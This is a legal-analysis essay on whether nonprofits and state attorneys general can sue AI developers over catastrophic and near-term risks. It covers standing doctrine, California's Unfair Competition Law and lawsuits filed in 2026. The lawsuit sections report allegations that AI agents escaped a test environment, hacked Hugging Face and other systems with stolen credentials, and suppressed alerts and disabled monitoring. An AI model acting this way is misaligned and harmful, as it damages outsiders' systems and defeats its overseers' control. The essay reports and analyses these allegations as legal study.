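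Public Citizen responded with an estimate that the weaker rule raised a member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000. Even the low figure was higher than the cancer risk in the NRDC case, and the harm here was death. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008) because it found the numbers unreliable. The group's statistician had included recalled tyres, which often fail because of defects and not low pressure. He had also counted the cars in which the group's preferred standard would trigger an earlier warning, but not the 39 percent in which the warning would come later. Judge David Sentelle complained that if judges continued with this kind of analysis, they would look more like "legislatures rather than courts". He had a point, since the preliminary question of who may sue had led to a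 long statistical dispute.

### A disaster that would strike every member at once

Suppose an organisation the size of NRDC sues over an AI model that has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise harms no one. The same multiplication gives a very different result.

| Harm | Risk to each member | Expected number of members harmed | Chance that at least one is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
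| Skin cancer, industry estimate | 1 in 200,000 | about 2.5 | about 91% |
| Skin cancer, agency estimate | 1 in 129,000 | about 3.8 | about 98% |
| AI catastrophe | 1 in 100 | about 4,900 | 1% |

The expected number of victims is about 2,000 times the industry's figure for skin cancer, yet there is a 99 percent chance that no member is harmed. The members' risks are fully correlated, because one event would kill all of them or none. If the same 1 percent risks were independent, somebody in the group would almost certainly die.

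A large membership helped the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) because a tiny risk to each person made it nearly certain that at least one member would be harmed. It does not help an organisation that fears an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe would harm its members all at once. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe is a 1 percent chance that a member is harmed, whether the organisation has ten members or ten million, so its claim is no stronger than that of one member suing alone.

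The AI group has two advantages over NRDC. Each member's risk is far higher, and the group can identify who would be hurt. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let environmental groups rely on the statistical likelihood that some unidentified member would be harmed, and required them to name at least one member who would be. The AI group could name any of its members, whereas NRDC could not have known which of its members would get cancer. Federal appeals courts still disagree about when a future injury to members is enough for standing, according to *Smoke and Mirrors*, a comment in the UCLA Law Review.

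The case would then depend on whether a 1 percent chance of death is "substantial" for a single person. It would be under the ruling that accepted a 1 in 200,000 risk of skin cancer, but not under the one that rejected a one in three risk of identity theft. Most federal judges would probably say it isn't, especially if the 1 percent covered several decades, because a harm that distant is hard to call imminent.

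Large organisations would be better placed to challenge AI harms that affect people separately. If a model helped criminals defraud a few people in every city each year, a group with half a million members could be almost sure that some members would lose money, and it could probably soon name one who had.

### Whether judges should set a threshold at all

In *Substance or Illusion*, Leiter (2009) argues that courts should not require a minimum probability of harm. She had helped write NRDC's briefs, so she was not neutral, but her objections don't depend on that case. She argues that even a small risk of death is a real burden on the person who bears it. She also objects that the D.C. Circuit applies its threshold even when the figure comes from the government's own experts, so the threshold excludes more than bad science. It also forces citizens to pay for elaborate statistics before a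 court will consider whether an official broke the law. Leiter thinks legislators are better suited than judges to decide which small risks should count as injuries.

Some other appeals courts had been more willing to hear cases about unlikely harms. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), one let a consumer challenge the government's failure to keep possibly diseased cattle out of the food supply, despite the small chance that he would catch mad cow disease. A dissenting judge thought this was as absurd as letting any citizen sue NASA for doing too little to stop meteorites. But a meteorite strike is in some ways a close analogy to an AI catastrophe, and a big enough one would be worth preventing.

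Bradley and Young think courts rely too heavily on standing when a harm is uncertain. The Constitution sets no minimum probability, and judges are not good at estimating probabilities, so courts should ask which institution ought to decide whether a given risk is enough. The probability also depends on how one describes the injury. After a data breach, identity theft may be unlikely, but if the injury is wrongful exposure to that risk, it has already happened. Bradley and Young would mostly choose the description based on the law the plaintiff invokes. They would address worries about premature suits through the rules on whether a dispute is ready for decision and what a court may order.

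Bradley and Young would also limit *Clapper* to cases in which nobody can readily tell whether the challenged policy affects the plaintiff at all. An AI catastrophe does not raise that problem, since everyone is exposed and the doubt is whether the harm will happen. The distinction seems sensible, and it would remove a precedent that defendants rely on heavily. But it would not help a plaintiff much today. If the underlying law defines the injury, she needs a law that makes it wrong to expose her to the risk, and ordinary negligence law usually requires actual damage. Bradley and Young's approach would matter more if Congress passed an AI safety statute that gave people a right not to bear certain risks.

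*Standing Uncertainty* (Sand 2015) proposes that judges applying the footnote in *Clapper* weigh the likelihood of a harm together with its size. The proposal is meant for plaintiffs who have already changed their behaviour out of fear. It should help those who fear a small chance of an enormous disaster, but its effect is limited because standing counts only the plaintiff's own loss. American regulators often value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a 1 percent risk of the plaintiff's death would count as a loss of more than $100,000. That is a serious injury by the standards of most lawsuits, but it would be no larger if the disaster also killed billions of other people.

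### A particle collider and two nuclear plants

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the federal court in Hawaii, which later dismissed *Hunt*, to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that it would create tiny black holes or exotic matter that could consume the Earth, and argued that American agencies should have studied the environmental effects before helping to pay for it.

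The judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September without ruling on the physics. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and did not control the project, so the law on environmental studies did not apply. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, but on the ground that Wagner lacked standing. It said he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear is not an injury. The judges added that the American government had only observer status at CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, so any destruction of the Earth could not be attributed to the government's failure to write a study.

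Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a similar result in February 2010 on different grounds. A German citizen living in Switzerland argued that the state's constitutional duty to protect life required her government to intervene in experiments at CERN. The court refused to take up her complaint because she had not explained coherently how the experiments would cause a disaster. Neither the size of the feared harm nor a general distrust of physics excused her from doing so. The judges reasoned that otherwise people could block any research they disliked by imagining a bad enough outcome.

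In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), written before the appeal, the law professor Eric Johnson argued that judges who cannot check the physics can still examine how the experts reached their conclusions. They can ask whether scientists have had to replace earlier safety arguments that turned out to be wrong, and whether the people who assessed the danger had a stake in the project. His approach suits AI rather well. A judge cannot work out when a model might escape human control, but can find out whether a company graded its own safety tests or relaxed its rules shortly before a release.

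Plaintiffs suing over AI also start from a stronger position than Wagner did. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe, partly because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. There is no comparable natural evidence that advanced AI is safe. Several leading AI developers are also American companies, so a federal court could order them to stop.

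*Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) is more encouraging for plaintiffs. People who lived near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina challenged a federal law that capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The Supreme Court let them sue because the plants would warm the lakes they used and release small amounts of radiation, and because the companies probably would not have built the plants without the cap. It did not decide whether the risk of an accident was enough to let them sue. The neighbours could still argue about compensation for a nuclear disaster, but the Court upheld the cap.

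If Congress capped AI developers' liability for catastrophes, people living beside a planned data centre might be able to challenge the cap by showing that the company would not build there without it. The noise and fumes from its generators would be ordinary injuries that don't depend on any theory about AI. Without such a law, the neighbours could complain about the fumes but would have difficulty turning that complaint into a case about the model, because the company could cure their injury by fitting cleaner generators or training the model somewhere else.

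### Risk estimates from the developers themselves

Wagner had to argue against the defendants' scientists, but people suing AI companies can often quote the defendants' own executives, as the nonprofits did with Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate. A company would find it awkward to call a danger fanciful after its chief executive had publicly estimated its likelihood. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements as evidence against it.

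Such an estimate would help most at the start of a case, when, as Justice Barrett noted in *Bost*, general factual allegations may be enough to show injury and judges assume they are true. Later the plaintiff has to produce evidence. Public Citizen's detailed calculations failed because the judges found mistakes in them, and an executive's remark in an interview usually comes with no calculation. A company's formal risk report would be better evidence, especially if it described test results.

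Even an estimate that everyone accepted might not meet the D.C. Circuit's test, which requires a substantial increase in risk from the decision under challenge. If the overall danger were 25 percent and would fall to 24.5 percent if one company abandoned its next model, the plaintiff could attribute only half a percentage point to that company. The company might argue that abandoning the model would increase the danger, because less careful rivals would take the lead. To answer that argument, the plaintiff would need an estimate of the risk with and without that model, and developers have little reason to publish one if it could be used to sue them.

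## Nonprofits suing AI companies in US state courts

All of Tamlyn Hunt's claims rested on Hawaii law, but he filed them in a federal court, so he had to meet the federal test for standing. State courts don't have to apply that test. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a mineral-lease case that taxpayers and a teachers' association had won in Arizona's courts. The justices thought these plaintiffs would have lacked standing in a federal court, but accepted that Arizona's courts were free to hear the case.

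States have used this freedom in very different ways. Texas courts apply a test much like the federal one. North Carolina's highest court ruled in 2021 that a candidate could sue a political group over a television advertisement that broke disclosure rules, without showing that the advertisement had harmed him, because a state statute gave him the right to sue. California falls in between. Its constitution does not limit judges to "cases" and "controversies", but in *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022) a state appeals court ruled that a job applicant could not sue over a defective background-check form because he had suffered no real harm from it.

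California matters most for AI because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters there. It also has a business statute that organisations with paid staff can sue under fairly easily.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff sue over violations of almost any other law, including one that only officials can normally enforce. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company called Stop Youth Addiction sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children. The sales were a crime, but the Penal Code gave private companies no right to sue over them. The California Supreme Court let the case continue because the UCL supplied that right. Stop Youth Addiction could sue without having lost anything itself because the UCL then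 let anyone sue on behalf of the general public.

Some lawyers abused this rule. One Beverly Hills firm sued large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants over minor violations, then offered to settle for cash. In November 2004, about 59 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 64, which lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition". The attorney general and local prosecutors can still sue without having suffered a loss.

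The loss requirement is stricter than the federal test in one way. Someone who fell ill from pollution would have an injury in federal court, but she could not sue under the UCL unless the illness also cost her money. The amount can be tiny, though. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let people sue over locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, because they had paid for locks they would not otherwise have bought.

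A plaintiff with a small loss can also request a very broad injunction. The UCL lets a judge restrain anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and a plaintiff can therefore sue before the practice begins. The company doesn't need customers yet, so the statute could in principle cover a decision to train a model. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court confirmed that one person who meets the 2004 test may seek an injunction that mainly protects the public. A federal court would ask whether the injunction would prevent a future injury to the plaintiff herself.

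### When staff time counts as lost money

A nonprofit that opposes AI development has spent money on opposing AI companies, but it usually hasn't bought anything from them or lost property to them. Whether that spending counts as a loss was unsettled until *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023).

The association, which represents doctors, objected to a policy under which the insurer Aetna threatened to drop doctors who sent too many patients to providers outside its network. The association's staff investigated the policy and advised doctors on how to deal with it. It estimated that this took 200 to 250 hours that staff would have spent on other work. Aetna argued that advocating for doctors was what the association already did, and two lower courts agreed that it had lost nothing.

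The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that an organisation has lost money if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its mission. The mission must be genuine and older than the dispute, and resources spent on suing or preparing to sue don't count. Salaried hours do count, because the organisation paid for them and could have used them for something else. At an assumed $50 an hour, the association's loss would have been $10,000 or a little more.

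Federal law once looked similar. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court let a housing charity sue a landlord who had falsely told Black applicants that no flats were vacant, because the lies had interfered with the charity's counselling and referral service. Many lower courts took this to mean that any organisation could sue if it had diverted resources to fight a practice. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in the 2024 mifepristone case, but a charity can still sue in federal court if a defendant disrupts its existing service.

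The AI companies could still challenge *Aetna* by arguing that the California test narrowed when the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed *Havens* a year later. Voters declared in Proposition 64 that they wanted to stop lawyers from suing without a client who was injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". The California Supreme Court accordingly gave "injury in fact" its federal meaning in *Kwikset*, and it relied partly on *Havens* in *Aetna*. The nonprofits could reply that California's judges decide what a California statute means, and that voters in 2004 can hardly have adopted an interpretation that appeared twenty years later. A trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna* for now, so this argument would probably matter most on appeal.

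One can also fairly object that *Aetna* brings back much of what voters abolished, at least for organisations with a payroll. The California Supreme Court answered that lawyers cannot invent a client in order to sue, because the organisation must already have a mission and its legal costs don't count as a loss. That rule would have stopped the Beverly Hills firm. Individuals like Hunt still can't sue if they spend two years of evenings campaigning for AI safety but lose no money or property.

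### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against seven legal entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund is the first plaintiff named on the complaint. Public Citizen is the consumer group that lost the D.C. Circuit case about tyre-pressure warnings. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI was set up in 2025 to warn about advanced AI. The nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

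The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence, which roughly matches human abilities, or superintelligence, which exceeds them
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
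- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The first two are development decisions, which are normally the hardest to challenge. The nonprofits want an injunction that covers both. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reported that they have asked the judge to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day they sued. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Existing chatbots could apparently stay on sale.

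Hacking is the easiest of the five practices to connect to an existing prohibition, because California makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer system knowingly and without permission. In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege several incidents besides the July 2026 break-in. For example, they say AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. The companies would presumably answer that they did not know what their agents were doing. The nonprofits could reply that this excuse is weaker for a company that keeps releasing such agents after the first few incidents.

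No California statute forbids building a superintelligent machine. The nonprofits rely on public nuisance law to challenge that work, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains. According to Ali Swenson of the Associated Press, they say the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. Those allegations follow California's Civil Code, which defines a nuisance partly as something that injures health or obstructs the free use of property.

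According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), the complaint also uses the UCL's ban on unfair practices. California courts disagree about what "unfair" means. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it goes against a policy the legislature has put into law. Under the weighing test, a judge can consider small chances of enormous harm, but the companies can also present all the benefits of their products. Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits too readily treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Nobody can predict with certainty how an aircraft or a drug will behave either, and regulators permit both. That is a reasonable point about the evidence, but regulators approve aircraft and drugs before they are sold, and frontier AI has no equivalent approval process.

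### What each plaintiff has lost

The nonprofits' lawyers seem to have written their claim to standing with *Aetna* in mind. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say advances in AI forced them to divert resources from activities they had already planned. Swenson adds that they attribute this to the harms threatened by "each of the companies' advancing AI models". The word "each" matters because the UCL requires a loss "as a result of" the defendant's own practice, so staff time spent on an OpenAI incident would not obviously support a case against Meta.

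EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable says it moved resources from other work to AI risks. If that work on AI was real and came before any plan to sue, Irreplaceable seems to qualify under *Aetna*. Public Citizen should also be in a good position. It has existed since 1971 and works on many consumer issues, so work on rogue AI agents takes time from its other work. Heat Initiative would have to explain how cyberattacks and bioweapons threaten its mission, which concerns children. That is possible, but the connection is less direct.

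The Alliance for Secure AI may have the most difficulty showing a loss, even though it specializes in AI. Warning people about advanced AI is its planned work, so a judge may ask what it gave up to do it. *Aetna* provides a partial answer, because the insurer made much the same objection to an association that exists to help doctors. The Alliance could say that it dropped a campaign on one AI problem to deal with a more urgent one. This may not matter much in practice, since one plaintiff with a sufficient loss could probably keep the case going.

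A harder question is whether money spent on a danger that has not materialised counts towards standing. Doctors were already asking for help when the California Medical Association responded to Aetna's policy. The AI groups have responded partly to break-ins that had happened and partly to a loss of human control that may never happen. The court in *Aetna* referred to a practice that "threatens" an organisation's mission, which suggests that the practice must be real but the damage need not be complete. A judge who disagreed might let the nonprofits challenge only the release of agents that hack.

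Standing in these cases does not depend on the probability of a catastrophe. Public Citizen needed death statistics to challenge the tyre rule, but it needs timesheets to show standing in San Francisco. The probability would still matter a great deal later, when the judge decides whether the companies have created a nuisance and what remedy to order.

The location of the conduct might also be a problem. California courts presume that the state's statutes do not apply to conduct outside the state. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the UCL to unpaid overtime that non-residents had worked in other states, even though Oracle had made the relevant decision in California. AI companies train many models in data centres outside the state, so the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that managers and researchers in San Francisco or Mountain View are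 carrying out the unlawful practice there, even when the chips are elsewhere.

Bot Mutiny found no response from any defendant and no ruling on 13 November, and none appears to have been reported since.

### The special-injury rule in public nuisance

The nonprofits had good reason to bring their public nuisance claim through the UCL instead of suing for public nuisance directly. For centuries, judges have held that a public nuisance is mainly the government's business, and that a private person may sue only over a special injury, one different in kind from what everybody else suffers. In the 1530s, the English judge Anthony Fitzherbert gave the classic example of a ditch dug across a highway. Travellers who are merely delayed may not sue, but a man who rides into the ditch at night and is hurt may sue over his fall.

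California's Civil Code allows a private person to sue over a public nuisance if it is "specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise". In *Venuto v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1971), people living near a factory complained that its smoke aggravated their allergies and breathing problems. An appeals court ruled against them because their harm was more severe than the rest of the neighbourhood's but of the same kind. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), owners of offices near an airport feared that its fuel tanks would explode. They also lost, partly because the tanks endangered everyone in the area and partly because a fear of future injury was not enough.

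The fuel tank case is an unfavorable precedent for anyone who fears an AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe would endanger everyone on Earth in the same way. By contrast, a platform or library whose systems an AI agent has broken into is like the man in the ditch. It could sue over the break-in, and perhaps for an order to prevent another. But it might be satisfied with compensation and better safeguards, and it may be a customer of the company it would have to sue.

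The UCL may let the nonprofits avoid the special-injury rule. They argue that a public nuisance is "unlawful" and therefore an unlawful business practice, which they can challenge if they have lost money, even without a special injury. *Stop Youth Addiction* supports this argument, as does *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), in which customers used the UCL to enforce a federal law on savings accounts even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law. The California Supreme Court reasoned that Congress had removed one way to sue without forbidding others.

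The companies can cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), which held that a plaintiff may not use the UCL to get around an absolute bar in another law, and argue that "but not otherwise" is such a bar. The nonprofits would reply that those words limit only who may bring a nuisance claim, and theirs is a UCL claim. Their reading seems to fit the cases somewhat better, but neither *Rose* nor *Stop Youth Addiction* involved a rule as old or as deliberate as this one. A judge uneasy about halting an industry could reject it on defensible grounds.

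The same borrowing could support less ambitious claims. A 2025 California statute, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and only the attorney general may seek penalties for breaking it. *Rose* suggests that a nonprofit with a qualifying loss might ask for an injunction ordering a company to comply. The court would then have a definite rule to enforce, though the order would not freeze development.

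### Moving the case to federal court

A defendant can move a case from state court to federal court, a step called removal, if the federal court could have heard it in the first place. AI companies have a motive to do this because the nonprofits would probably fail the federal test for standing. But a federal court has no power over a case if no plaintiff has standing, and a federal statute requires it to send a removed case back to state court (remand) for that reason. A lack of federal standing would therefore not normally end the lawsuit.

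A defendant that removes a case to federal court and then disputes the plaintiffs' standing can end up back in state court. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), two drivers sued a car park operator in an Illinois state court because their receipts showed the expiry dates of their payment cards. The operator removed the case, then promptly asked the federal court to dismiss it because the drivers had suffered no injury. An appeals court ordered the case back to the Illinois court. The party that removes a case has to show that it belongs in federal court, which in this case required the drivers to have standing, and the operator had argued that they did not.

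The AI companies would also need a ground for removal to federal court. Federal courts can hear disputes under state law between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake, but a defendant generally cannot use that ground when it or a fellow defendant is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Four of the five developers are based in California, so filing in San Francisco helps a plaintiff keep the case in state court. OpenAI could probably have removed Hunt's case if he had sued it in a Hawaii state court.

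The other main grounds for moving the case to federal court are that it really depends on federal law, or that the defendant was acting for a federal officer. The nonprofits' complaint relies on California law. A company that supplies AI to the military might try the federal-officer ground, but it would have to connect its government work to the practices the nonprofits challenge.

Even a weak attempt to move a case to federal court can delay it for years. Three local governments in California sued oil companies over climate change in state court in 2017. The companies removed the cases to federal court, a federal judge sent them back in 2018, and appeals kept the question open until April 2023. A delay of nearly six years would matter more in a dispute about whether to train the next AI model than in one about rising seas. It could decide the outcome, because several generations of models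 would come out before anyone heard the evidence. A company has 30 days after receiving the complaint to remove a case, so the San Francisco defendants may still have had this option in early December.

The nonprofits' case could also reach the U.S. Supreme Court, even though they could not have started it in federal court. *ASARCO* held that a state court's ruling against a defendant is itself an injury, so the defendant may ask the Court to review any federal question in the case. If the nonprofits won in California, the companies could ask the Court to decide whether the injunction conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

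### The District of Columbia's consumer statute

The District of Columbia lets some organisations sue even if they have suffered no loss themselves. Under its Consumer Protection Procedures Act, a public-interest organisation may bring a case on behalf of consumers if a consumer could have brought it and the organisation has a sufficient connection to those consumers' interests. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021), the District's highest court let an animal welfare group challenge advertisements that called the company's meat "natural". The group did not need to show that the advertisements had injured it or to find a dissatisfied customer.

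Companies rarely defeat these cases by moving them to federal court, either. Federal judges in Washington have repeatedly sent them back to the local court, often because each consumer's share of the claim is far below the $75,000 threshold.

The statute covers what a business tells consumers and how it deals with them, so it suits complaints about safety promises better than complaints about danger. If a company promised the public that it would not release a model until outside experts had tested it, then released the model before they had done so, a nonprofit could plausibly sue over the broken promise. The company might argue that its promise was only an aspiration, but in *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola* (2024) the same court held that a business can mislead consumers with general statements about its environmental goals, and it revived a lawsuit over Coca-Cola's claims to be sustainable.

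The statute would be little help against a decision to train a model, because the model has no customers yet. A company that lost a case about a safety promise could comply by withdrawing the promise, and still release the model.

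## State attorneys general suing for the public

Every US state has an attorney general, an official who can sue companies on the state's behalf, and voters elect most of them. At least ten had sued OpenAI by the end of November 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court as the four nonprofits in San Francisco, four days after they filed. The nonprofits have to prove that AI took up their staff's time, but Bonta does not have to prove that his office lost anything.

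### Powers that do not depend on a personal injury

Article III's standing requirements do not bind state courts, and a state can enforce its own laws against a company without having been harmed itself. An attorney general still needs a legal basis for the case, and the relevant ones for AI are parens patriae, consumer-protection statutes and the power to abate a public nuisance.

Parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country", is a state's power to sue to protect the well-being of its population. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico sued Virginia apple growers who had allegedly turned away its workers in favour of Jamaicans. The case involved fewer than 800 temporary jobs, but the U.S. Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue. The Court required harm to a substantial part of the population and a public interest beyond the claims of particular private people. A harm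 that everyone shares therefore strengthens a state's claim to sue, although it is a problem for a private plaintiff.

Parens patriae is much less useful against a harm that may never happen. In 1900 Chicago opened a canal that sent its sewage towards the Mississippi, and Missouri complained that people in St Louis would catch typhoid. The Supreme Court ruled in 1901 that Missouri could sue, but in 1906 it decided against the state because Missouri had not proved that the bacteria survived the journey. A state that sued over the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic could also be allowed to bring its case and then lose for lack of proof.

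An attorney general suing under a consumer-protection statute has to show that the company broke it. To prove deception under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general has to show only that a statement was likely to mislead the public, even if no one can be found who believed it. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. Florida's statute also lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a company that is only likely to break it. The attorney general must first decide that the case serves the public interest.

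To prove a public nuisance, an attorney general must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The special-injury rule, which stops most private people from suing, does not apply to attorneys general. Because abating a nuisance means removing it, the court considers the continuing danger as well as past victims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order that made paint companies pay to find and remove lead paint in older homes. The local governments that sued had to prove that the companies had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous, but they did not have to identify poisoned children.

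### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents escaped from their test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

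Bonta sued on 16 November. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment it had not properly secured. He relies on the UCL and on a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials abate a public nuisance. He wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance and civil penalties, which the UCL caps at $2,500 per violation. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

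Much of this challenges testing, a development decision that private plaintiffs struggle to contest in court. Bonta connects testing to consumer law by saying that OpenAI misled ChatGPT's many customers and the public when it promised secure, closely monitored tests. The nuisance claim doesn't require customers. Bonta argues that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments.

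OpenAI may object that nuisance law does not cover a lawful product, as it argued in Hawaii. Oklahoma's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2021, throwing out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. The objection seems weaker here because OpenAI wasn't selling anything when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The case looks more like one against a quarry whose blasting throws rocks onto neighbours' land.

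The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, OpenAI will have difficulty presenting the July attack as a freak accident. But the number does not show how serious the other episodes were, and a judge would want to know how many affected outsiders' computers.

The admission also shows an advantage attorneys general have over private plaintiffs, who usually have to file a lawsuit before they can demand documents. Bonta could issue subpoenas before suing. He complains that OpenAI answered them mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, but a nonprofit would not have received even that. Other states have used the same power. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported that New York's attorney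 general, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI in June 2026 for a coalition of 42 states.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. In *Hunt*, the existence of rivals helped defeat standing. That should matter less here because Bonta does not have to prove redressability, but it may affect what the judge is willing to order.

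Bonta's case is also narrower than the nonprofits' request for a freeze. He writes that AI has "great potential" if companies develop it safely, and he mainly objects to how OpenAI secures and monitors its tests. A judge could order better isolation and closer monitoring without deciding how capable AI should become. Such an order would make another break-in less likely, but a company could comply with it and still build a superintelligent system. Monitoring also may not be enough, because according to Bonta, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

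### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) is mostly about ChatGPT's users. It alleges that the chatbot aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and collected children's data. It also sues OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a judge found one violation for each of 100,000 users, the penalties could total $1 billion.

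OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that Florida had raised a federal question by citing the national law on children's online privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. OpenAI also could not rely on the rule for disputes between citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen of any state. In mid-September, Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reported that the federal judge had sent the case back. It returned to state court in less than four months, compared with nearly six years for the California climate cases.

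On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that Uthmeier argued OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the motion as under deliberation, and the press does not appear to have reported a ruling.

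A week before the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. It could argue that the pause makes an emergency order unnecessary. Florida could answer that a company can end a voluntary pause at any time, and that an order would burden OpenAI little while the pause lasts.

A bigger problem for Florida is that it requests much more in the motion than the June complaint seems to support. A judge could find that ChatGPT misled parents and still question why the remedy should cover a model that no parent has used. The request about minors fits the complaint much better, and a cautious judge might grant only that request.

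### Eight more states and British Columbia

Other states also responded to the Hugging Face attack. In August, a coalition of 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI. The letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) criticised the company for letting an agent run without the classifiers that stop released models from attempting high-risk hacking. The coalition demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Such a letter has no legal force, but Alabama followed it with a subpoena under its law on deceptive trade practices.

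On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege mainly that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some users to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled people about its safety. They want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

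That last demand would require the company to prove that its model is safe before continuing, whereas normally the state has to prove that a practice is dangerous. Researchers have no agreed way to prove that an advanced model is aligned, so the order might amount to an indefinite ban. A court would probably want a clearer test, such as approval by a named outside evaluator, because a company has to be able to tell whether it is obeying the order.

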